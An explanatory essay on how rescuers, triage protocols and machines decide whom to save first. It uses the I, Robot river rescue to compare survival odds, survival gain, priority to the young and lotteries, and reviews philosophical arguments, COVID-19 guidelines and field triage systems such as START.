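# Whom Should a Machine Save First? Survival Odds and Human Priorities in Rescue and Emergency Care

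## What must a rescuer decide when not everyone can be saved?

A rescuer who cannot reach everyone in time has to choose whom to help first. Ambulance crews and hospital doctors make this choice after accidents and in epidemics, and software and robots have begun to take part in it. The 2004 film *I, Robot* gives a fictional example that includes survival odds. A crash sends two cars into a river, one carrying a police detective, Del Spooner, and the other a girl named Sarah, who is ten or twelve depending on the account. A robot jumps in and rescues Spooner but leaves Sarah, who drowns.

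Spooner distrusts robots from then on. He later tells Susan Calvin, a psychologist of robots, that the machine had calculated his chance of survival at 45% and Sarah's at 11%. "11% is more than enough," he says in dialogue reproduced in KDnuggets' *Asimov's 4th Law of Robotics*. "A human being would have known that." IMDb's plot summary gives the same figures and adds that he had wanted the robot to go to Sarah.

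Robots in the film obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. This law can't tell the robot which car to swim to in the river, because either choice leaves someone in the other car to drown. The robot needs another rule for choosing between people, and it follows the rule of going to whoever is more likely to survive. Spooner's alternative is less clear than he makes it sound. He might mean that a child comes first whatever the odds. But "more than enough" suggests a weaker rule, that once a child has a real chance, an adult's better chance no longer matters. Under that rule, the robot would go to Sarah if her chance of survival were 11%, but perhaps not if it were a tenth of a percent.

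There are four main candidates for the missing rule. Under expected-survival maximization, the rescuer acts so that the largest number of people can be expected to live, which in the river means saving Spooner. *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, a review of early COVID-19 guidelines for intensive care, found that this aim was widespread. Priority to the young gives extra weight to saving people who have lived fewer years, which favours Sarah if the weight is large enough.

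Priority to the worst off means giving extra weight to whoever is in the worst position, which could be the sickest person, the one least likely to live, or the one whose life as a whole has gone worst. Sarah has the lower chance and would have had the shorter life, so here this norm tends to agree with priority to the young. The two norms conflict when the choice is between a lightly injured child and an old man who is bleeding to death.

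The remaining option is to refuse to rank the two lives and toss a coin. Some people choose this, at least when the odds are close. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of the British public, included a question about moving a ventilator between patients with survival chances of 49% and 51%. Of the respondents, 37% would toss a coin and 34% would favour the patient with the better chance.

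In practice, allocation rules often combine several norms. In the United States, the national transplant network, OPTN, gives people waiting for a lung transplant a score out of 100. According to OPTN's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, survival on the waiting list has a weight of 23.6, which favours people who will die soon without a lung. Survival after the transplant has the same weight, and joining the list before age 18 has a weight of 18.9. People had to choose these weights, because medical facts alone can't determine how much a patient's youth should matter relative to their chance of survival.

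### What the percentages measure

A survival probability is the estimated chance that a person lives if helped. Since the person might have lived anyway, a rescuer who wants to know how much good the help would do needs the survival gain, which is the chance of living if helped minus the chance of living if not helped. Intensive-care doctors use the same idea. *Rationing and Triage of Admissions to Intensive Care* defines benefit as the predicted increase in a patient's probability of survival, and notes that some patients who leave intensive care alive would have survived without it. The *Israeli Position Paper* on COVID-19 triage calls for doctors to compare the expected outcome in intensive care with the expected outcome on an ordinary ward.

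The difference can reverse the robot's decision. Suppose Spooner, a fit adult, had a 36% chance of getting out of his car unaided, and Sarah had none. With help, his chance is still 45% and hers 11%.

| Whom the robot helps | Spooner's chance | Sarah's chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Spooner | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Sarah | 36% | 11% | 0.47 |

The last column adds the two chances to give the average number of survivors. Over a hundred such crashes, helping the Spooners would leave about 45 people alive and helping the Sarahs about 47. Help adds 9 percentage points to Spooner's chance and 11 to Sarah's, so a robot meant to save the most lives would go to Sarah, even though Spooner's chance of surviving with help is about four times hers. It would choose Sarah whenever Spooner's unaided chance was above 34%.

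The same holds for any number of people. Each person has a chance *h* of surviving with help and *u* without it. If the rescuer can help only one person, the expected number of survivors is the sum of everyone's *u*, plus *h* − *u* for the person helped. The sum of the *u*'s is the same whomever the rescuer picks, so the choice affects only the gain, *h* − *u*. If the rescuer can help several people, the expected number of lives saved is the sum of the gains for those helped.

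Spooner does not say whether the robot calculated the chances of surviving with help or without it. The natural reading is with help, because it would be strange to compare the chances without help and then rescue the person who needed it less. KDnuggets also describes the river as certain death for everyone in the cars, so from here on we assume that both Spooner and Sarah would die without help. Rescue then raises Spooner's chance of survival from zero to 45% and Sarah's from zero to 11%, so the expected number of lives saved is 0.45 if the robot goes to Spooner and 0.11 if it goes to Sarah.

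Hospitals cannot make that assumption so freely, but some policies rank patients by their probability of survival alone. A COVID-19 framework from Vitalité (2021), a health network in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, gives priority to the patients most likely to survive until they leave hospital. If all the patients would die without a ventilator, this selects the same people as ranking by gain. If some would recover without one, it can rank a patient who needs the ventilator below one who doesn't. The US lung score avoids this problem by including probable outcomes both with and without a transplant. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Allocation Score* explains an earlier version, which combined a candidate's probable outcome over the next year without a transplant with the probable outcome over the first year after one.

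A triage protocol that increases the expected number of lives saved can still cause many deaths. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* estimated what a French protocol would have done to 225 patients if intensive care had stayed full during a COVID-19 outbreak. Denying or withdrawing care from the lowest-priority group would have caused 32 avoidable deaths. It would also have freed 1,225 patient-days of intensive care, enough to treat 92 other people who would very probably have died without it. Of those, 60 would have lived, for a net gain of 28 lives. Under a still worse shortage, with care only for the top-priority group, the estimate was 92 lives gained and 52 lost, for a net gain of 40. Both estimates count every extra survivor as a full life gained, which is reasonable only because those patients had so little chance otherwise. The net gain alone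 does not settle the ethical question, because the people who would have died are different from those who would have been saved.

Some rules count years as well as lives. They use expected life-years, which are the survival gain multiplied by the number of years the person would probably live afterwards. *Rationing and Triage of Admissions to Intensive Care* notes that a survivor who lives for ten years is a better result than one who lives for ten days. This measure still favors Spooner over Sarah. If she has 70 years ahead of her and he has 40, saving her is worth 0.11 × 70, or 7.7 expected life-years, and saving him is worth 0.45 × 40, or 18. The measure would favor Sarah only if she had more than four times as many years left as Spooner, which means he would need to have fewer than about 17.

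So Spooner's verdict must rest on something other than the quantity of life saved. *Should we deny ICU admission to the elderly?* distinguishes two reasons for favouring the young. The first is that older patients are less likely to survive intensive care, which matters under a rule that maximizes benefit. The second is the view that older people have already had their "fair innings", which would still apply if young and old patients had the same odds of survival and the same number of years left.

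### Sharing out rescue and imposing danger

Spooner and Sarah were both in the water before the robot arrived, so it was dividing help between people whom something else was about to kill. KDnuggets follows this scene with the question of whom an automated car with one passenger should kill when two children suddenly run in front of it. This is a different problem because the car itself is the danger, though the two are easy to confuse since each ends with somebody dead and somebody alive.

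In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot uses two cases to isolate this difference. In Rescue I, a team is racing in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide when it hears of one person in trouble somewhere else. The team drives on to the five, and the one dies. In Rescue II, the one person is stuck on the narrow track that leads to the five, and the team can reach them only by driving over him. In both cases, either five people live and one dies, or the reverse. Yet Foot thinks, as most readers will, that the team may drive on in Rescue I but must stop in Rescue II, where the man on the track is "in no danger unless from us".

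In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) distinguishes the duty to aid people from the duty not to injure them, and holds that the second is generally stricter. A doctor with one large dose of a scarce drug may give it to five patients who each need a fifth of it, even though a sixth patient who needs all of it will die, because the choice is between aiding some people and aiding another. But the doctor may not kill someone to make a serum that would cure the five, because that would injure one person to aid others.

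Cars can fall on either side of this distinction. In Foot's 1967 paper, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only onto a track with five men on it or a track with one. The driver will injure somebody either way, so the conflict is between two duties not to injure, and the driver should do the least injury possible. An automated car whose brakes have failed, with people on every path, is in much the same position. A car that could mount the pavement and hit a pedestrian to save its own passenger from a rockfall is closer to the jeep in Rescue II.

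A norm for rescue need not apply to cars, because the people who lose out have different complaints in the two cases. Sarah and Spooner both had a claim to help, and the robot could meet only one. The pedestrian on the pavement instead has a claim not to be hit by the car, and it is no weaker if she is old, ill, or likely to survive the impact. One can therefore believe that a rescuer should go to whoever has the best odds of survival and still deny that a car should aim at whoever has the worst.

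Rules for self-driving cars also cannot simply be applied to rescue and hospital care. Germany's rules come from the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). According to the World Economic Forum's *Germany has developed a set of ethical guidelines for self-driving cars* (2017), a car that cannot avoid hitting someone must do the least harm it can, and may not choose by age, gender, race or disability. In an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the commission explained that programming a car to reduce casualties in general is defensible when nobody knows who the victims will be, but that nobody may decide on the death of a particular individual. A rescuer usually has to choose between particular individuals. The ban on weighing age in a crash also does not settle whether a hospital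 may weigh it when two patients need the last bed.

The philosopher James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He compared a man who pushes a child's head under the bathwater with a man who finds the child drowning and does not pull it out, and judged them equally bad. If Rachels is right, Rescue II is no harder than Rescue I, and one norm might do for robots and cars alike. Foot replies that both men do something terrible because the second has a strong duty to save the child, but this does not make the duty to save as strict as the duty not to kill in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* adds that if one matched pair of cases could prove that killing is never worse, another pair could equally prove that it is. Rachels's example shows that the distinction between killing and letting die sometimes makes no difference,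 but it seems to be decisive in Rescue II.

The boundary between killing and letting die is not always clear. Taking a ventilator away from a patient who is using it looks like killing, but Foot finds it morally indistinguishable from letting the patient die. The British public seems a little less sure that the two are equivalent, since in *Which factors should be included in triage?* somewhat fewer people would move a ventilator to the patient with better prospects than would give that patient a free one.

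### Machines that meet these choices

Triage means sorting patients into an order of treatment when staff cannot treat them all at once. Software already helps staff do this consistently in Britain's NHS 111 telephone service and, through a tool called eCTAS, in Canadian emergency departments. These tools help allocate attention among people who are already ill, and a human stays involved.

Search robots and drones do a similar job at the scene of a disaster. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has been running a contest for them because, it says, a disaster often produces far more victims than there are medics. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the final, in which a simulated tornado had struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were in collapsed buildings and basements, some were slumped in cars, and others were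 wandering about asking for help. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million prize with custom-built drones and three robot dogs.

Machines of this kind advise medics rather than decide who gets treatment. DARPA's *Transforming Combat Casualty Care* describes algorithms that read sensor data and pick out casualties whom medics should examine urgently. DARPA's *Systems Competition* rules for the final included a separate exercise that scored how well the machines worked with medics, and Tech Briefs' *Inside DARPA's Push to Reinvent Battlefield Triage* stresses that humans keep control. Still, a medic who can reach only a few people will tend to start with those the software has flagged, so even an advisory ranking affects who gets help first.

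Robots more like the one in the film are still at the stage of a request for designs. DARPA began looking in May 2026 for robots that could link up to drag wounded people to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs, according to Peck's *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026). A robot that can drag one person at a time would have to leave another wounded person behind while it did so.

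Automated vehicles mostly raise the question of whom a machine may endanger, rather than whom it should save first. An automated ambulance would face both questions on the same trip, so it would need one rule for which call to answer first and another for what to do about a pedestrian in the road. Foot's jeep example is a reason not to use the first rule for the second decision.

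## Why save whoever is most likely to survive?

In 100 crashes like the one in *I, Robot*, a robot that always went to the person with a 45% chance of survival would save about 45 people, while one that always went to the person with an 11% chance would save about 11. Anyone who prefers the second robot has to explain what makes up for losing about 34 more lives.

That is the simplest case for maximizing expected survival. In *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, law professors Perry and Zarsky call the principle "intuitively compelling".

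The case for saving whoever is most likely to survive depends on three premises. The first is that everyone's survival matters equally. The second is that it is therefore better for more people to survive. The third is that when nobody can be sure who will survive, the value of a rescue attempt is proportional to its chance of success. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise, but people disagree about whether it supports the other two.

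### Each life counts for one

In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek denied that a rescuer must save five strangers rather than one, and suggested tossing a coin to decide. He argued that each of the six stands to lose one life and nobody suffers the sum of five deaths, just as many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, agrees that nobody in such a group has a migraine but thinks this is irrelevant. A single person might decide that fifty headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine, even though the headaches never occur together. If pains at different times can add up to more suffering, Parfit sees no reason why pains in different people cannot.

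Taurek also argued that since the one stranger may save himself rather than the five, a rescuer may also choose to save him. Parfit replies that the stranger may do this because his own life is at stake, an excuse that a rescuer who loses nothing either way doesn't have. Taurek also compared favouring the larger group to favouring the rich. Parfit answers that someone who favours the rich gives each rich person extra weight, whereas nobody among the five gets more weight than the one. He concludes that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

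I doubt this would persuade Taurek, who thinks equal concern for people requires giving them equal chances of rescue. But it does show that a rescuer can save the larger group without valuing the person outside it any less.

Parfit's conclusion that "more count for more" also does not decide between Spooner and Sarah in the river, because each attempt would save only one person. Berndt (2011), in *Should the probabilities count?*, notes that philosophers had given little thought to cases in which the chances of success differ. The choice between Spooner and Sarah is still easy, because both attempts aim to save one life and one is about four times as likely to succeed. A rescuer who values the two lives equally should prefer that attempt, regardless of their attitude to risk.

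Weighing outcomes in exact proportion to their probability matters when one option could save more people but at lower odds. Suppose a rescuer can either take a 10% chance of saving ten people or save one person for certain. The expected number of lives saved is one either way, so maximizing expected survival gives no reason to choose one over the other, but many rescuers would have a preference. Yeo's *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* studied choices between saving more people at lower odds and fewer at higher odds, and found that people differ considerably in how much risk they accept. This is less of a concern for a hospital system that makes thousands of separate choices, because the total number of lives it saves will probably be close to the expected number. For a single rescue, the argument for choosing the better odds is more secure than the argument for adding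 up expected lives.

### Choosing a rule without knowing your place

Someone who doesn't care how many people are saved in total might still want the rule out of self-interest. The philosopher John Rawls proposed testing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", where people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) applies this test to a coastguard who can reach either one sailor or five before a storm hits. A person who might be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of living if the coastguard saves the five, but only 1/2 if the coastguard tosses a coin.

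The same reasoning applies to survival odds. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* describes a version by Singer and colleagues, in which a rational egoist considers two people who need the same treatment and assumes an equal chance of being either. In the river case, the egoist has a 22.5% chance of survival (half of 45%) if the robot tries to save the person with better odds, 5.5% if it tries to save the other, and 14% if it tosses a coin.

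The bioethicist John Harris rejected this use of the veil. According to Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* course notes, Harris held that people behind the veil all have an equal interest in living, and that they cannot prefer that one patient be saved rather than the other because they do not know which one they are. But the egoist can still prefer the rule that makes her more likely to survive.

The harder problem is that real people often know which one they are. Davies (2023), in *Disability discrimination in emergencies*, recalls that Taurek allowed an exception for a publicly owned rescue boat, whose owners might all agree in advance to save the greater number. But Taurek limited the exception. If few people live in the south of an island, the southerners know the boat will go north in an emergency, so they have no reason to agree. Davies thinks some disabled people are in the southerners'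 position when a hospital ranks patients by their prospects. Someone who knows she will always have Sarah's odds has a 5.5% chance of survival under a coin toss and none if the robot saves whoever has the better odds.

One reply is that people with good odds also know their position, and could reject a coin toss on the same selfish grounds. If everyone had a veto, no rule would be accepted, which is why Rawls has people choose without knowing their own position. This reply is fair, but it means the rule is now justified by what each person would choose if forced to be impartial, rather than by being good for each actual person. That brings the argument back to Parfit's idea of equal weight.

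In *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, the legal scholar and bioethicist Persad (2020) offers the more practical reply that ranking by prognosis probably saves more disabled people too. Most disabilities do not affect a patient's chance of surviving treatment. Many disabled people were also especially likely to catch COVID-19, for instance because they lived in group housing, so they had much to gain from a policy that saved more patients.

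Persad imagines twenty patients with a 50% chance of survival if treated, twenty with a 10% chance, and only twenty treatments. To make the case harder, Persad then supposes that just five patients in the first group have disabilities, while everyone in the second does. The expected numbers of survivors are:

| Survivors | Better odds first | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 20 patients with a 50% chance | 10 | 5 |
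| Among the 20 patients with a 10% chance | 0 | 1 |
| All patients | 10 | 6 |
| Patients with disabilities | 2.5 | 2.25 |

So even here, ranking by prognosis saves slightly more disabled patients than the lottery does. But if the first group had four disabled patients instead of five, the two policies would save equal numbers of disabled people, and if it had three, the lottery would save more. Persad's claim therefore depends on who falls ill.

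It also does not help the twenty patients with poor odds, who lose the only chance they had. Persad accepts that they would fare worse, but says the loss may not be large because most of them would die even with treatment. That is true, but it gives them no self-interested reason to accept the rule.

### Raising one person's chance

The philosopher Zach Barnett tries to persuade Taurek's followers by starting from a premise they already accept, that a rescuer who can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else should do so. Barnett (2021) gives a short version of the argument in *Save the Five*, a post on a philosophy blog, and a longer paper with the same title develops it step by step.

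The argument begins with one man, Alex, who is in danger. Somebody rolled a die yesterday, and nobody knows the result. One button saves Alex only if the die came up 1, and another saves him only if it came up any other number. A rescuer should obviously press the second button, which gives Alex a 5/6 chance instead of 1/6.

Now there are six people, numbered 1 to 6. The person whose number came up on the die is on a small island and the other five are on a big one, but the rescuer does not know who is where. For each person, the rescuer must choose either "save this person only if they are on the small island" or "save this person only if they are on the big island". That makes 2⁶, or 64, possible plans. Choosing "small" for everyone saves one person, just as sending a ship to the small island would, while choosing "big" for everyone saves five.

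If a plan has "small" for somebody, switching that person to "big" raises their chance from 1/6 to 5/6 and makes no difference to the other five, so the premise rules out the plan. That leaves only one of the 64 plans, "big" for everyone. The rescuer therefore saves the five without having added one person's life to another's.

Someone might still prefer to choose "small" for person 1 and "big" for the rest. This plan saves all six people if the die came up 1, and four otherwise, so it does not make a death certain. *Save the Five* acknowledges that some moral theories favour such a plan because the plan might leave nobody with a complaint. But it gives person 1 a 1/6 chance of survival, when choosing "big" would give them 5/6 without making anyone else worse off. It also saves about 4.3 people on average instead of five.

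A more serious objection is that rescuers usually know who is on which island. Once they do, sending the ship to the big island does nothing for the person on the small one. A follower of Taurek could therefore favor saving the five only when rescuers lack this knowledge, and otherwise toss a coin.

*Save the Five* responds by asking what the rescuer would have to learn to cancel her duty to the five. Learning that the person on the small island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six hardly seems enough, and neither does learning a full name or seeing a photograph. Deep knowledge of all six lives might make a difference, but then the coin toss would not apply to strangers, and Taurek's own examples were about strangers.

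In the comments on the blog post, the philosopher Daniel Muñoz answered that the same vagueness arises in other choices. Someone who knows a great deal about a job in the arts and a job in business may reasonably judge neither better, even if they can't say how much they had to learn before that judgment became reasonable. Barnett replied that Muñoz's defence would still not cover strangers, and that facts such as social security numbers seem irrelevant, not just too minor to matter.

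Barnett's cases vary the numbers, but the argument can also apply to odds. Suppose a coin toss put one of two people in the car with a 45% chance and the other in the car with an 11% chance, and the robot doesn't know the result. Going to the car with the better odds gives each person a 22.5% chance, while going to the other gives each 5.5%. Barnett's premise then favours going to the car with the better odds for each person separately.

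The extension works less well when the poor odds come from something about the person rather than the seat they happened to be in. Unlike a place in the alphabet, a chronic lung disease may put the same patient last in one comparison after another, and that patient never had an equal chance of good odds. So the argument is strongest for accidents, where almost anyone could have been in either seat. It is weakest for people whose odds are persistently poor, who also have the least self-interested reason to accept the rule.

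### The claim of the person left behind

Miller Tate (2022), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Pandemic Rationing*, thinks choosing patients by their odds of survival wrongs the person who loses. If two patients need the only free intensive-care bed and the hospital gives it to the one more likely to survive, the other gets no chance at it, despite having, on this view, a claim to fair consideration.

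Miller Tate separates harming people from wronging them. A slate that falls off a roof harms the person it hits, but nobody has wronged that person unless someone attached or maintained the slate carelessly. With one bed for two patients, some harm was unavoidable, but the hospital could have avoided the wrong by drawing lots.

Miller Tate rejects the natural objection that the patient with worse odds had a weaker claim because the bed would probably do less for them. On this view, each patient stands to gain the same thing, survival, and nobody receives 45% of it. Planners calculate the expected benefit, but neither patient has an interest in that number. Miller Tate accepts that drawing lots would save fewer people, but suggests that avoiding wrongful deaths may matter more than avoiding deaths.

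Parfit grants that tossing a coin has some merit, because it gives the one person a chance, but he thinks that saving five lives outweighs this. The person left behind suffers an undeserved misfortune, but a coin toss can only transfer it to others: "Making more depend on luck will not abolish bad luck." *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes an intermediate position that both numbers and equal chances have moral value, including when the odds differ.

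A defender of the rule can also argue that it doesn't ignore Sarah's claim, since the robot would have gone to her if her odds had been better. The other people who could be saved have as much interest in surviving as she does, and tossing a coin in each of the hundred crashes would save about 28 people, 17 fewer than following the better odds.

Miller Tate's argument also goes further than most people would. If any chance above zero gives an equal claim, a patient with one chance in a thousand should get an even draw against a patient with a 90% chance. Some advocates for disabled patients stopped short of this. Davies quotes a 2020 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues opposed excluding patients with a "lower (but non-negligible)" probability of survival. Spooner's "more than enough" expresses much the same idea. This approach needs a cut-off, however, and Davies, who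 is sympathetic to it, is troubled that any figure seems arbitrary. Sarah, with her 11% chance, would have an equal claim to Spooner's if the cut-off were 10%, but no claim against him if it were 15%.

### The 2020 recommendations

In March 2020, as hospitals prepared for shortages, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues published *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They made six recommendations and held that maximizing benefits matters most in a pandemic. They argued that the risks and sacrifices being asked of health workers and the public would be hard to justify if the promise of saving lives proved false.

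The recommendations put saving lives ahead of lengthening them, so years of life count only between patients with a similar likelihood of survival. They leave out predictions about quality of life, which would take too long to collect and would raise ethical and legal problems. In practice, patients who could recover with treatment would come before those who would probably die even with it and those who would probably recover without it. This roughly ranks patients by how much treatment improves their chance of survival, not by that chance alone. Doctors may also take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with better prospects, provided that patients know of this possibility when they are admitted.

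Saving the most lives also depends on how long each patient needs treatment. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of survival if treated for twenty days, while two others each have a 45% chance if treated for ten. Using a bed for the two patients in turn saves 0.9 expected lives instead of 0.6. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, therefore give first priority to patients with the highest chance of survival and the shortest treatment. Bioethics Today's *Disability, Likelihood of Survival, and Inefficiency Amidst Pandemic* opposes counting the length of treatment against disabled patients. It concedes that ignoring this factor would save fewer lives, but holds that the gain in fairness "would not be a waste".

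Emanuel and colleagues thought no single value was enough. They gave priority to health workers, who are hard to replace and who save others, and used participation in medical research as a tie-breaker. For patients with similar prognoses, they recommended random selection, such as a lottery. Treating people in order of arrival would favour those who live near a hospital and penalize those who fell ill later because they had followed public health advice. And when doctors have little time and information, a lottery is better than drawing fine distinctions between patients with similar chances. Perry and Zarsky disagree and often prefer a queue.

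Someone still has to decide how close two prognoses must be to count as similar. Chances of 45% and 11% are far apart by any reasonable standard, so under these recommendations the robot was right to go to Spooner. If Sarah's chance had been 43%, the robot should have drawn lots.

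## How do triage protocols rank the injured?

Under the 2020 recommendations, the last ventilator goes to the patient who is more likely to survive. An emergency department on an ordinary night usually treats the patient closest to death first. Doctors call both practices triage, and which one they follow depends largely on whether the people they pass over will get treatment later or not at all.

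### Larrey and the armies that followed

Most scholars credit Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, with the first formal system of battlefield triage, according to *Triage in Medicine, Part I* by Iserson and Moskop (2007). Armies of the time left the wounded where they fell until the battle ended. In *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, Turner and Shah (2024) put the resulting delay at 24 to 36 hours and say Larrey's horse-drawn "flying ambulances" cut it to about one hour. Surgeons had also treated senior officers first, even when lower ranks had life-threatening wounds, according to *Historical Impact of Baron Dominique-Jean Larrey* by Dhamrait, Barthel and colleagues (2026).

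Larrey instead wrote in his memoirs that the "dangerously wounded should receive the first attention, without regard to rank or distinction", and that the others could wait, because the badly mutilated would otherwise die within hours. He also treated enemy soldiers.

This rule depends on a soldier's chance of surviving without prompt help but not on his chance with it, so a man whom no surgeon could save would still come first. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson addressed this problem with a rule close to ranking by survival gain. He told surgeons to concentrate on men who needed immediate treatment and would probably benefit from it. Men with slight wounds could wait, as could men who would probably die even with treatment.

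A surgical manual from the First World War added the surgeon's time to the calculation. Iserson and Moskop quote its advice that an urgent case needing lengthy treatment might have to wait, because surgeons could treat a dozen others, almost as urgent, in the same time. Under this approach, surgeons may let a man die whom they could have saved.

Other military planners put the lightly wounded first because they wanted to return soldiers to the fight, not to save the most lives. When the first penicillin reached American forces in North Africa in 1943, doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea rather than to soldiers with infected wounds. Ranking by urgency or survival odds would not have put the gonorrhoea patients first, but they could soon return to duty.

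### The emergency department

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. A nurse first assigns level 1 to anyone who needs a life-saving intervention at once, such as a patient whose heart has stopped. Level 2 is for patients who could get worse quickly, such as those with chest pain that may come from the heart.

For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will require, so the bottom three levels reflect expected workload more than danger. Blood tests, scans and stitches count as resources, but prescriptions and crutches do not. A patient with a high fever and a cough who needs both blood tests and an X-ray is at level 3. Someone who needs only stitches is at level 4, and someone who needs only a prescription is at level 5.

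Canada's scale relies on symptoms instead and includes target times. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a review of such scales, lists targets of 15 minutes for the Canadian scale's second level and two hours for its fifth.

None of these scales ranks patients higher because they are likely to survive. In practice, the patients ranked highest on the American index are less likely to survive. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, cites a 2003 study of an early version of the index in seven emergency departments, where 25% of level 1 patients died within 60 days and no level 5 patients did. About one in ten Americans whose heart stops outside a hospital survives, which is close to Sarah's chance in the river, yet these patients are still treated first.

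This makes sense because the department expects to treat everyone. A person with a sprained ankle can wait an hour or two, but a patient in cardiac arrest would die. Larrey's rule works well under these conditions if the nurse can tell who is in danger, but nurses can't always tell. Basu also reports a 2023 audit of 5.3 million visits, in which nurses assigned the wrong level 32.2% of the time. They usually overestimated urgency, but of the patients who turned out to need a life-saving intervention, they assigned only about two-thirds to the top level.

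### START at the scene of an accident

After a bus crash or an explosion, the first crew to arrive may face dozens of casualties and have no time to examine each one properly. According to Los Angeles County's *Case of the Month*, the most common triage system for such emergencies in the United States is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a fire department and a hospital in Newport Beach, California, developed in the early 1980s.

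START is meant for responders with little training, who should need no more than 30 seconds per casualty. They go through four checks in order and stop as soon as one settles the category:

1. **Walking.** The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a particular spot. Those who do so get a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. **Breathing.** If a casualty is not breathing, the responder opens the airway by repositioning the head. A casualty who still does not breathe gets a black tag, and one who starts breathing gets a red tag, for immediate treatment. Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute also gets a red tag.
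3. **Circulation.** A casualty with no pulse at the wrist gets a red tag. An older version of this check uses the nail bed, which should regain its colour within two seconds after the responder presses it.
4. **Commands.** A casualty who cannot follow a simple instruction, such as "squeeze my hand", gets a red tag. Anyone left gets a yellow tag, which means that treatment can wait a while.

Three hypothetical passengers are hurt in a bus crash. Amir has a broken wrist and walks to the meeting point, so his tag is green. Beth has a broken thigh and can't walk, but she takes 24 breaths a minute, has a pulse at the wrist and squeezes the responder's hand when asked, so her tag is yellow. Carl has a severe head injury. He takes 20 breaths a minute and has a pulse, but he doesn't respond to instructions, so his tag is red. The crew should treat Carl first, then Beth, then Amir.

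START doesn't estimate anyone's chance of survival, but some invented chances can show what its order achieves. Suppose the only ambulance can take one of the three now and will return for the others in two hours.

| Passenger | Tag | Chance if taken now | Chance if left to wait | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Green | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Beth | Yellow | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
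| Carl | Red | 12% | 0% | 12 points |

Ranking the passengers by their chance of survival with prompt help would reverse the START order and put Amir in the ambulance, although he doesn't need it. Ranking them by survival gain gives the same order as START. Urgency is often a reasonable stand-in for survival gain, because people who will soon die without help have the most to gain from it if it works.

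The two can differ when treatment probably won't work. If Carl's chance with prompt treatment were 5% instead of 12%, taking Beth first would save more lives on average. Carl's tag would still be red, because the four checks would give the same results.

START also doesn't distinguish between people with the same tag. If Spooner and Sarah were both still breathing but unable to follow instructions, both would get red tags, even though his chance of survival was 45% and hers was 11%. A robot that used START alone would need another rule to choose between them.

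Real disasters are often less orderly than the protocol is designed for. Iserson and Moskop cite a review of American disasters, which found that bystanders drive most casualties straight to a hospital without triage at the scene.

### People not expected to survive

START comes close to using survival odds only when it assigns the black tag. A casualty in cardiac arrest would be at level 1 in an emergency department, but gets a black tag at the scene of a disaster because they aren't breathing. The same condition gets a different priority because a disaster crew trying to restart one heart would have to neglect several people it could probably save.

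Many protocols have a category called "expectant", for people whom staff do not expect to save under the circumstances. *A translational triage research development tool* (Khorram-Manesh, Nordling and colleagues, 2021) identified 17 triage systems and compared the criteria of seven. All seven used breathing to decide whom to count as dead. Only one, SALT, had a separate grey category for casualties who are in immediate danger but unlikely to survive with the resources available. Under SALT, the same person might be red, the category for immediate treatment, after a bus crash near a large hospital and grey after an earthquake.

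A patient's rank can depend on the available resources as well as the injury. The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of doctors, once recommended a list of disaster categories that Iserson and Moskop reproduce. The lowest category includes people with burns or radiation injuries so severe that nobody could save them at that location. It also includes patients who need surgery so complex that a doctor must choose between them and others. Some of these surgical patients could survive if they were the only casualties.

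Doctors who leave such patients untreated may feel they have abandoned them. The WMA's *Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters* (1994), which the association revised in 2017 and withdrew in 2023, held that doctors have not failed a person in mortal danger if the aim is to save the greatest number of people. It still required them to give pain relief, to ask someone to stay with the patient if possible, and to base the choice only on the patient's medical condition and likely response to treatment.

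A responder can easily put someone in this category by mistake, and the mistake may be fatal. Iserson and Moskop describe a proposal to add a blue tag to START, ranked between red and yellow. Inexperienced crews could use it for casualties who look almost hopeless, without giving up on anyone. The drawback is that every blue casualty who dies anyway will have received care before people with yellow tags.

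### Why children get a different test

In 1995, Lou Romig, a doctor at Miami's children's hospital, designed JumpSTART, a version of START for children. A US government page, *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, describes it as probably the most common triage method for children in American mass-casualty incidents, though researchers have done little formal testing of how well it works. It was originally for children up to age eight, but Los Angeles County uses it for everyone under fourteen.

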